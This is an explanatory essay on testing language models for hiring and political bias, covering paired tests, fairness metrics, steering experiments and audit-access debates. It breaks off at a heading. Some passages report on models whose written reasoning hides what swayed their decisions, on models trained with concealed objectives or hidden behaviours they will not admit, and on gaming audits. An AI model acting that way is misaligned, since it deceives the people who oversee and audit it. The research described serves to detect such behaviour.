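# Can published test results reveal bias in AI systems that their own developers cannot read?

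## What bias, opacity and published testing mean

A language model is a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a passage. Employers can use one to rank job applications. For example, a retailer hiring store managers might receive 1,000 applications, send each one to the model with the job description, ask for a score out of 100, and interview the 200 applicants with the highest scores. Whether the model treats women and men alike matters to every applicant, but nobody, including the company that built the model, can find out by reading it.

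People test the model instead of trying to read it. They feed it applications, record the scores and look for a systematic difference in how it treats one group and another. "Bias" here means such a difference and, for a model that discusses politics, also a systematic difference in how it treats opposing views. Testers can keep their results private or publish some of them for others to check. How much the published results prove depends on the kind of bias, exactly what the testers publish, and whether they claim to have found bias or that there is none.

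### Why developers cannot look the answer up

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are billions of numbers. The software turns an application into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next word. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts until the predictions fit the training text, and later rounds adjust them towards answers that raters score highly. No engineer chooses the value of any individual weight. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers who look inside a model see "vast matrices of billions of numbers". He concedes that nobody at Anthropic can say precisely why a model picks one word over another.

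In older screening software, a programmer might have written a line that subtracts five points for any employment gap longer than a year. Anyone with the code can find that line, notice that it counts against people who stopped work to raise children, and delete it. A language model can learn a similar penalty from its training text, but the penalty comes from the combined effect of a great many weights, and no line in the file corresponds to it. The developer can copy, run and change the weights without knowing that the penalty exists.

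This was still true in September 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the leading laboratories do not know exactly how their models think, and that they test a model's behaviour much as one would test a person, by setting a task and watching. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, calls the behaviour of general-purpose models "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Researchers who study the internals directly can identify some of the concepts a model uses, though according to Amodei in 2025 they had found only a small fraction.

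### Four kinds of bias

The most direct check for bias is to change the name on an application from Michael to Emily and leave every other word the same. If the score drops, and keeps dropping when the tester repeats this with other applications, the name is the cause, since nothing else differs. This is a paired test, in which two inputs differ in a single feature. A consistent gap across many pairs means the system treats matched cases differently. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, frames the underlying question as whether a rejected applicant would have got the same answer if he had been of a different race.

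Different selection rates show up in the retailer's own results, with no need to alter anything. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get an interview. Dividing it by the rate of the most-selected group gives the impact ratio. A ratio below 0.80 fails the four-fifths rule, which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes as the dominant US legal test for adverse impact. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that researchers have several names for equal selection rates, including statistical parity, demographic parity and equal acceptance rate.

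Equal selection rates can still put unequal numbers of men and women on a shortlist. If 300 of the 1,000 applicants are women, equal rates put 60 women on a shortlist of 200, while a rule of equal numbers puts 100 there. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) draws this distinction and adds that equal rates do not address disparities that existed before anyone applied. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) states the further objection that the measure ignores background factors that may bear on fairness. Experience would be an obvious one for a store manager. A tester can partly meet the objection by comparing rates only among applicants with similar experience.

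If the retailer knew which applicants would have made competent managers, it could count the model's mistakes. The true positive rate is the share of competent applicants whom the model shortlists, and the false positive rate is the share of the other applicants whom it shortlists. A system has different error rates if either rate differs between groups by more than a set margin. Researchers call the absence of such differences equalized odds. Equal error rates are probably closer than equal selection rates to what most people mean by fair judgement, but they are much harder to measure. The retailer never sees how the 800 people it turned away would have done, so it has to rely on a substitute, such as the opinion of experienced recruiters, who may be biased themselves.

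A model that ranks applicants can also answer an employee's question about the minimum wage, and its answer may be slanted toward one political view. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a model without slant as one that gives opposing views equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would count as slant. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides political bias into five forms: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing political questions without a valid reason.

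These definitions cover slightly different behaviour. A model that declines every political question treats both sides alike, but it shows bias by OpenAI's definition. Anthropic also counts refusals, but separately from its main score for even-handedness. It acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to define or measure political bias.

### Passing one test and failing another

If the retailer's model ignores names but marks applicants down for gaps in employment, swapping Michael for Emily changes nothing, so the model passes the paired test. But if gaps are more common among the women, the retailer will still interview women at a lower rate than men.

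The opposite can also happen. In the table below, the women happen to be the stronger group, and the model takes points off for a woman's name.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Competent applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Shortlisted | 100 | 100 |
| Shortlisted and competent | 90 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 45% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 5% |

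This model selects four in five of the competent men but fewer than half of the competent women. Its selection rates don't reveal this disparity, because the impact ratio is 1, but a paired test would detect the penalty on the name.

Suppose the developer removes the penalty, and the new version shortlists 55% of the competent people and 5% of the rest in both groups, so error rates are now equal. The shortlist of 200 has 125 women and 75 men. The selection rates are therefore 25% and 15%, and the impact ratio is 0.6. The model fails the four-fifths rule, this time to the disadvantage of men.

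Better engineering does not get round this. A group's selection rate is the true positive rate times the group's share of competent applicants, plus the false positive rate times the share of everyone else. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates comes to

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (0.4 − 0.2),

where 0.4 and 0.2 are the shares of competent women and men. That is zero only if the model shortlists incompetent people as readily as competent ones, in which case it is useless. Barocas and colleagues boil the formal definitions of fairness down to essentially three, which exclude one another, and hold that none is enough for a conclusive claim of fairness. Equal selection rates and equal error rates are two of them; the other asks whether a given score means the same thing for each group.

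American employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, which match these measures only loosely. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that disparate treatment is intentional, while disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral falls more harshly on a protected group, which can be unlawful even without intent. So a failed paired test does not by itself show that an employer meant to discriminate.

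People disagree about whether unequal selection rates should count against an employer at all. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the federal guidelines on employee selection, which contain the four-fifths rule, adopt an unconstitutional reading of the statute. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, points out that the federal shift does not bind the courts and leaves the statutory basis for disparate-impact claims in place. The opinion does not change what an impact ratio measures, though a court may now treat a ratio of 0.6 differently.

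### Who tests, and what they can publish

In the example, the developer is the provider because it builds the model and serves it to customers. The retailer is the deployer because it uses the model in a decision. The EU's AI Act makes much the same distinction in its definitions, which are on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. It also uses the term "downstream provider" for a firm that builds its own product on somebody else's model.

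Bias can come from the provider, which trains the weights, or from the retailer, which writes the instructions that accompany each application. The same weights can produce different scores under different instructions, so a provider's test of the bare model does not establish how the retailer's tool behaves. The weights may also change from one month to the next, even if the retailer calls the model by the same name (its model identifier).

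An outside checker is anyone who tests the system, or re-analyses somebody else's test, without working for the developer or the retailer. It might be a university group, a newspaper or a rejected applicant's lawyer. Most have only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs. White-box access would also let them examine or alter the model's weights and internal activity. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), computer scientist Danaé Metaxa contrasts this with a financial audit, in which the company must hand over its data. AI auditors typically work from outside the company, without its consent or help. The regulator is the public body that enforces the rules, which under the AI Act means a national market surveillance authority.

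Any of these parties may publish some or all of the following:

- the score, such as an impact ratio of 0.93
- the method: how the testers made their pairs, how many they ran, with which model and instructions, and who or what marked the answers
- the test items, here the altered applications themselves
- the model's answers, meaning every score it gave and any reasons it wrote
- the records behind an audit of real use: who applied, how the model scored them and who got an interview

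Developers publish different combinations of test materials. For its political test, Anthropic published scores, the method, the set of paired prompts and the instructions for its LLM grader, a language model that marks another model's answers. OpenAI published scores, a description of the method, some sample prompts from a set of about 500 and a shortened version of the grader's instructions. Some testers keep the items secret, as a sealed test set, so that developers cannot train on them. Publishing records of real applicants also raises privacy problems.

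### Finding bias and ruling it out

Testers can show that a system is biased with one well-measured case. If women's names lowered applicants' scores across several hundred pairs, the system is biased however it treats age or ethnicity, and testers can establish this without seeing the weights. A claim that the system is unbiased would also cover everything they did not test.

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) distinguish between flagging groups for which a model performs badly and certifying groups for which it performs well enough. Both tasks require only the model's predictions on cases outside its training data, along with the true outcomes where the measure calls for them. They warn that equal results for a few broad groups do not rule out substantial gaps in smaller ones.

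The table above can hide such a gap. Suppose the model shortlists 4 of the 100 women over 50, 96 of the 400 younger women, and 20% of men at every age. The overall rate is then 20% for both women and men, so comparing the two shows no gap. Splitting the applicants by age as well would reveal it, but two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, with an average of 25 applicants in each. With groups that small, some will have low shortlisting rates by chance alone.

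Auditors also have to decide how large a gap must be to matter, because with enough applications a tester can detect a difference of half a percentage point, which few people would call unacceptable. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore has the auditor fix a tolerance in advance, say five percentage points, and test whether the gap exceeds it. To show a violation, the auditor needs one group whose gap is above five points even on a cautious reading of the data. To rule violations out, the auditor has to show that every group's gap stays below five points even on an unfavourable reading. Failing to find a gap is not enough to rule violations out, because the test may have been too small to detect one.

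Cherian and Candès consider it worse to certify fairness wrongly than to flag bias wrongly. Tang and colleagues think this depends on the test's purpose. In their view, a formal finding of violation should rest on strong evidence because a wrong one does serious harm, whereas in early screening it may be worse to miss a real gap. For published tests, Cherian and Candès seem the better guide, since people have reason to repeat a test that flags bias but may rely on one that finds none.

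No amount of testing can support an unqualified claim that the retailer's model is unbiased. As long as the share of competent applicants differs between women and men, any useful model will have unequal selection rates or unequal error rates. A clean result applies only to a named kind of bias, within a stated tolerance, among the groups tested.

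## What looking inside a model adds to testing it from outside

The company that built the retailer's model can record every number the model computes to produce a score. If the company could tell from those numbers how the model uses an applicant's sex or race, it could answer questions that might take an outside checker thousands of test applications. By late 2026, researchers could often find a trace of race or gender inside a model and show that the trace could change a decision, but they still had to run tests to learn whether it did so in ordinary use.

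### Finding race and gender inside a model

Interpretability researchers look for patterns in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. In one common method, they take many pairs of applications that differ only in the name, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, called a direction, is a list of numbers that captures how the activations change when the name changes. In a test called steering, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations partway through a new run and see whether the decision changes.

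*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) examines mortgage decisions by Google's Gemma 3 12B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers gave it 1,500 pairs of applications with identical finances, one with a typically Black name and the other with a typically White name. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names, and only 22 pairs got different decisions, so it would pass an ordinary paired test. But the gap between the two groups' activations inside the model grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The researchers then took 32 approved applications with White names and added 40 times the Black-minus-White activation difference in the middle layers, which turned almost all the approvals into refusals.

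The experiment establishes that Gemma carries information about race that could affect a mortgage decision, perhaps under instructions that the 1,500 pairs did not cover. But the researchers added 40 times the difference between names, and no application would produce a push that large. Adding the difference once is roughly what a real change of name does at that layer, and the 1,500 pairs had already shown that a real change of name hardly affects the decision. The researchers also steered with differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect, and they take this as evidence that the signal concerns race. But those differences were much smaller, so the same multiplier gave a weaker push. Steering also had different effects in other models, mostly affecting approved applicants with Black names in Qwen2.5 and producing no reliable changes in Llama 3.1.

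Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, also found a gap inside the model that did not appear in its answers. They used sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and their opposites to find a direction for expertise in the model's activations. They then asked three small open models 2,000 work-related questions, adding a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman", and measured how far the activations pointed towards "expert". This internal score varied with gender, race and income, whereas the reading level of the answers varied clearly only with income. The race and gender result is shaky because a caption in the same paper appears to report no significant differences between those groups. Steering one model along the expertise direction did change its decisions, moving the share of applicants it would hire from 50% up to 75% or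 down to 25%.

The best evidence that looking inside a model can expose a real bias comes from *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* by Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026). They asked four open models to judge the credit risk of 1,000 loan applicants and measured the effect of gender in three ways. The table gives the gap between women and men in predicted bad credit, in percentage points. A negative number means the model rated women as the lower risk.

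| Model | Changing the stated gender | Changing to strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

An auditor who tested Llama by swapping "male" for "female" would have found a gap of less than one point and might have stopped there. Steering suggested a gap of about five points. The researchers then replaced the applicants' stated gender with first names that, in US records, belong almost only to girls or almost only to boys, and found a gap of more than four points. Anyone can run this name test without the weights, but looking inside the model was useful because it showed that the first test was a poor one.

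Steering can also mislead about how a model will behave in use. Cyberey and colleagues had the models decide whether to convict a defendant from one line of speech. Steering Llama towards "Black" raised convictions, but when the prompt stated the defendant's race, Llama convicted Black defendants 14 points less often than White ones. A court that used the model on files stating race would get this lower conviction rate for Black defendants.

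### Why finding a bias does not mean being able to remove it

A programmer can delete the line of code that penalises employment gaps. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) looked for a similarly specific source of bias in four older open models, which continue sentences about "us" more warmly than sentences about "them". A small set of internal connections accounted for much of the difference. Disrupting these connections reduced the bias more than disrupting random ones, but it also damaged the models' grammar and common sense. Further training, whether to reduce the bias or on the works of Shakespeare, changed which connections mattered. A developer who located a bias in one version would therefore have to look for it again in the next.

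A sparse autoencoder offers a finer view by using a separate network to break activations down into thousands of features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used one on hospital notes and found a feature that responded to "African American" and also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. When they asked the model to invent patients who abuse cocaine, 88% of the patients were Black. Switching the feature off cut this to 46%, while telling the model to avoid stereotypes cut it to 64%. On more realistic tasks with real clinical notes, switching it off was not a reliable fix. Feature labels also need checking. A public catalogue described one feature as vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in the hospital notes it responded to heart-valve replacements.

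Tripathy and Buckmann also tried sparse autoencoders and found no feature for race, although their steering experiments had shown that the model contained this information. Similarly, the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that researchers have localised gender bias inside models, but that other demographic and cultural biases are often more diffuse. Finding nothing with one of these tools is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

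All of these experiments used fairly small open models. The developers of the largest commercial models can apply the same methods to their own weights, so the claim that they cannot inspect their models is too strong. They can search for a bias they already have in mind, and they will sometimes find it. But they cannot get a list of a model's biases from its weights, or a proof that it has none.

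### Asking the model for its reasons

The retailer could instead ask the model to explain each score. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. But Turpin and others showed in 2023 that this reasoning can omit what biased the answer. When they made (A) the correct answer in every worked example in a prompt, for instance, the models chose (A) more often but gave other reasons for their choice.

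Later researchers have found the same thing without planting a hint. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model read 30 sample cases and proposed features that might sway a decision, such as religion or a formal writing style. It then wrote two versions of each case, one with the feature and one without. The researchers counted how often the decision changed and checked whether the tested model had cited the feature as a reason. They reported a feature only if its effect was statistically significant and the tested model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

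Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other on the basis that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. Most effects across the three tasks were between 1.5 and 6 points. They included preferences nobody had told the testing system to look for, such as one for applicants who seemed proficient in English.

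Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's likely race, sometimes adding that it was irrelevant. For one race-related feature, it mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok's reasoning is therefore more informative to read, though a model that calls race irrelevant may still be using it.

Ahsan and Wallace could be surer of the cause because they introduced it themselves, by steering two models to treat patients as Black. They asked the models whether each patient was likely to become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other, and none of the written explanations mentioned race. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found that bias in a model's reasoning is, on average, only loosely linked to bias in its answers. Across five models and 11 kinds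 of bias, the correlation between the two was mostly below 0.6.

If the retailer's model writes that it marked an applicant down for being a woman, the retailer should take that seriously and test it, but it learns very little if the model never mentions sex. The method that found these omissions needs only black-box access, but it can find only the biases that the language model proposes. In a test where the researchers gave a model secret biases, the method detected 85% of them.

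### Searching for a hidden objective

A direct way to measure the value of access is to hide something in a model and see who finds it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed objective, to do whatever the automated scorers used in training would rate highly, even where those scorers are wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This is good evidence that wider access helps, but it does not show that the weights made the difference, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

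A larger experiment points the other way. Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not admit to when asked. Some, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, come close to political bias. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that had other models write varied prompts. Whether the agent found a behaviour also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained it into the model. That is a reason for caution about both experiments, because nobody trains a hiring bias into a model on purpose, and one that comes from ordinary text may be easier or harder to find than a planted one.

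### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to a model's internals. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor with black-box access, who sees only inputs and outputs, has to guess which inputs matter. A developer who knows which ones the auditor will test can train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying problem. The paper gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model tells conservative and liberal users what each would like to hear. With black-box access, she can only collect answers and compare them. With white-box access, which includes the model's internals, she can also test whether a simple classifier can tell from the activations alone which users said they were conservative. If it cannot, she has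 stronger evidence that the model treats both groups alike than matching answers would give her.

The classifier will usually succeed, but an auditor learns little about the model's answers from that. Gemma's activations differed between Black and White names while its decisions did not, and a model that can follow a conversation will presumably encode what a user says about politics. If the classifier fails, the auditor can't rule out that a better one would have worked, since sparse autoencoders missed race in Gemma.

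Developers also worry that inspection would leak their weights. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that prevents copying, or work on the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. They concede that nobody has yet designed an interface that is both secure and flexible enough.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor must at least be able to query the finished model. Training data cannot replace this access, because the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the training method and settings. Training code cannot replace it either. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, which shows how the car performs without opening the bonnet. Such tests also protect trade secrets,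 can cover situations that have not yet arisen, and still work after the developer rebuilds the model. New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring software, based on selection rates and impact ratios. Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor who knows the applicant pool needs any deeper access for these audits.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access cannot reveal what a developer intended and, citing Casper and colleagues, that it may not show how to fix a fault. The papers differ on what access auditors should get by default. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit is meant to be thorough, while Cen and Alur would add only as much as a particular test requires.

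If the law presumes that a hiring tool complies until an auditor shows otherwise, the company gains by disclosing as little as possible. Requiring the company to show that its tool complies gives it a reason to disclose more.

Cen and Alur have the better argument about impact ratios, because these depend only on outcomes. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument when a company claims that its model has no bias of a particular kind. The credit experiment partly supports them, because the auditors needed the model's activations to discover that their test was too weak, but they then needed another outside test to confirm the bias.

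A hiring manager may be harder to examine than any model. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that people accused of discrimination may lie about their reasons or may not know them. An investigator also cannot make a manager forget an applicant and judge the same application under another name, but can run both versions through an algorithm as often as needed. Kleinberg and colleagues agree that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code. They argue that discrimination can still be proved, as long as the law makes companies keep the training data and a record of what they trained the algorithm to predict, and make both available for examination.

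Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind software built for one kind of decision. If a company trains a program to predict which salespeople will bring in the most revenue, an investigator can ask whether revenue was a fair target. The retailer's language model was trained to predict text and then to produce answers that raters liked, and nobody set it a target for store managers. Examining the target therefore mostly doesn't work for a language model, though rerunning cases works as well as it does for older software. A rejected applicant, however, has no way to rerun the retailer's tool. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such legal safeguards, algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect than it is now.

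### What only the developer knows

Even an auditor with the weights would lack much of what the developer knows. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to information about how a company built and deployed a system. For example, if the auditor learned that the raters who shaped a model's answers came from one narrow group, she would know which social biases to test for first. She would also want to know whether the company filters the model's inputs or outputs, because from outside she cannot tell a fair model from a biased one behind a filter.

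Such knowledge can stay inside a company for years. Around 2017, as Cen and Alur recount, Facebook's news feed ranking gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider might have noticed that the feed was full of angry posts, but would have had trouble tracing this to a single number in the ranking formula.

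A provider that keeps usage logs can also see what people ask its model and how they phrase it, while an outside checker has to invent test questions that may not resemble real ones. In hiring, the retailer's records may be the most useful, since the provider may never see who got an interview.

Developers also know the results of tests they decided not to publish. In early 2024 Casper and colleagues wrote that developers mostly evaluated commercial models in-house and chose which methods and results to disclose. Suppose the provider tried twenty wordings of the screening instructions and published an impact ratio of 0.93 from the best one. An outside checker could repeat the published test and get 0.93 again, but would have no way of knowing about the other nineteen wordings.

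## How paired tests find bias from answers alone

An outside checker can run a paired test on the retailer's model by sending it the same applications under different names. The checker doesn't need access to the weights, the logs or the hiring records.

Social scientists used this method on human employers for decades before anyone tried it on a language model. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers in 2001 and 2002. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, one had a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. The researchers took the first names from birth records, asked 30 people which race they linked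 to each, and dropped names such as Jerome that many people did not link to either race.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A White name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience. Each résumé got its name at random, so the two groups were equally qualified on average.

A single employer's choice is weak evidence of bias. About 83% of employers called nobody, and one who called only a White applicant may have liked something else about that résumé. But 8.4% of employers favoured the White applicants, while 3.5% favoured the Black ones. Without bias, the two figures should be about equal.

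Language models are easier to test than employers. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving twice under different names, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send different ones. If a model processes each application separately, a tester can send it the same résumé under both names.

### Setting up the test

The tester first chooses one feature to vary. In hiring tests this is usually a name that suggests sex or race, while in a test of political slant it might be the side of an issue the user asks the model to defend. She must then write inputs that match in every other respect, which is harder than it sounds.

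Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, started from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and the transcript of a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every pairing of two sexes and four racial groups, and picked names at random from a list of 20 per group. They changed titles and pronouns to fit the new name, and removed or replaced other details that could signal sex or race, such as a mention of a husband or wife or a degree from a historically Black college. Every applicant was given a degree from one of three similar Texas universities. The researchers also asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and the answers generally matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Without this check, finding no gap might only mean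 that the models had failed to detect the applicants' race or sex.

If the versions differ in more than one way, the tester can't tell which difference matters. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. The models estimated between 1% and 2.8% more for the men. But the versions also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in four of the eight combinations of model and instructions they tried. In those four, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original gap.

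Next, the tester should fix the wording of the instructions, the model version and its settings before she sees any results. Otherwise, she could keep rewording the instructions until a gap appeared or went away. Afterwards, she can try other wordings to see whether the result holds. Gaebler and colleagues made four alternative wordings by translating their instructions into another language and back, and found similar gaps with each. Telling the model to follow federal guidance against discrimination also made little difference to the gaps.

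A model picks its words partly at random, so the same application might score 72 on one run and 75 on the next. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found that its main commercial model returned the same score for only about 35% of repeated identical requests, compared with 97% for a model the researchers ran themselves with the randomness switched off. A tester therefore needs many pairs, plus some repeats under the same name to measure how much scores vary when nothing has changed.

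A tester comparing the answers should also count the unusable ones. According to the supplement to Gaebler and colleagues' study, Mixtral 8x7B gave no usable rating for about a quarter of the applications. This happened 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian applicants than for White ones, so discarding those answers could distort the comparison.

Across the 11 models in the published study, women and non-White applicants received slightly higher ratings than men and White applicants. If a school had hired everyone above a given rating, the differences would have changed hiring rates by a few percentage points. The result held when the researchers replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. They suspect the pattern comes from the later rounds of training, in which developers try to correct bias, but an experiment on answers cannot confirm that.

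Comparing selection rates would have revealed much less. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, applied the four-fifths approach to GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants had higher selection rates than White applicants if only the top rating counted as selection, but lower rates if the top two ratings counted. The estimates were imprecise, and any gap could have reflected real differences between the applicants.

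### Testing whether chance explains the gap

Suppose the checker sends the retailer's model 1,000 résumés, each once under name A and once under name B, and asks it to accept or reject each one. The model accepts 60 résumés only under name A and 30 only under name B, and its decision on each of the other 910 is the same under both names. The gap in acceptance rates is (60 − 30) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

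The 910 matching pairs give no sign of which name the model prefers, so the standard test, McNemar's, looks only at the other 90. If the name made no difference, each of those pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and about 45 should favour each name. McNemar's statistic measures how far the split is from even:

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

If there were no real difference, chance would produce a value above 3.84 in 5% of tests, and statisticians conventionally call a result beyond that point significant. Chance would produce a value of 10 or more in about one in 600 tests, so it is an unlikely explanation here. That probability, about 0.0016, is called the p-value. The size of the gap is less certain, and the data are consistent with anything from about 1.1 to 4.9 points.

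If the model had accepted 300 résumés only under A and 270 only under B, the gap would again be 3 points, but the statistic would be 900 / 570, or about 1.6. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about one time in five. An outsider who sees only the 3-point gap cannot tell these cases apart, so testers should publish both counts.

The test also measures only whether the differences favor one name overall. If the model accepted 60 résumés only under name A and another 60 only under name B, the statistic would be zero, although 120 decisions had changed. Repeating the test with the same name would show whether the model's decisions vary as much when the name stays the same.

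Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied McNemar's test to 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. For each of 6,006 advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, they wrote four pairs of applicants, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model, at its lowest randomness setting, answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a telephone interview. The table shows four of the models. A positive gap favours White names, and the statistic includes the paper's small correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it.

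| Model | "Yes" only to the White name | "Yes" only to the Black name | Gap (points) | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 186 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 143 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 104 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 0.6 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured White names. Nine of the other 13 favoured Black names and four had no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

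Gao and colleagues tested only one model from the 2023 generation, so their conclusion that the direction of bias reversed between that generation and later ones is too strong. Gaebler and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5, and for teaching jobs it slightly favoured women and minority applicants. The kind of decision may matter as well. GPT-4o mini offered women telephone interviews 1.85 points more often than men in Gao and colleagues' test, but when Keita and colleagues had it act as a recruiter, it estimated salaries $899 higher for men, though their descriptions also differed. Each of these gaps is solid evidence about how one model did one task, but we can infer little from it about other models or tasks.

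### Why 25 repeats are not 25 cases

The example with 1,000 résumés shows that the model favors name A over name B. Even if A is Michael and B is Emily, this doesn't show that the model favors men over women, because it may treat Emily differently from other women's names. Sending Emily's application 25 times measures the model's response to that name more precisely, but the tester has still tried only one woman's name.

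Suppose the average scores for different women's names have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the mean) of 2 points, and repeated answers for the same name have one of 10 points. If the tester uses *k* names and collects *m* answers for each, the typical error in her estimate for women as a group is

√(2² / *k* + 10² / (*k* × *m*))

For the same number of answers, using more names reduces the error more than repeating one name. With 25 answers, the error is 2.8 points if they all use one name and 2.0 if each uses a different name. With 2,500 answers, the errors are 2.0 and 0.2 points respectively. Repeats reduce only the error from variation among answers for the same name, so the error from differences between names remains.

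A tester who counts every answer as a separate case will be too confident. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) gave a model 216 profiles of company founders 25 times each, but used only 36 names. One apparent change in bias had a p-value of 0.029 when each answer was treated as a separate case and 0.585 when each name was.

Testers can guard against this by using more names, as Keita and colleagues did with at least 670 full names per group. They can also check whether individual names matter. Gaebler and colleagues found that, within each group, the choice among their 20 names made little difference. The same problem arises when several pairs share anything else, such as a job advertisement. Gao and colleagues treated the four pairs for each advertisement as one case when they calculated the uncertainty, and their main conclusions held. They took their names from lists used in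 earlier field experiments but did not make the same adjustment for pairs that shared a name, so their margins of error may be somewhat too narrow.

### Many comparisons

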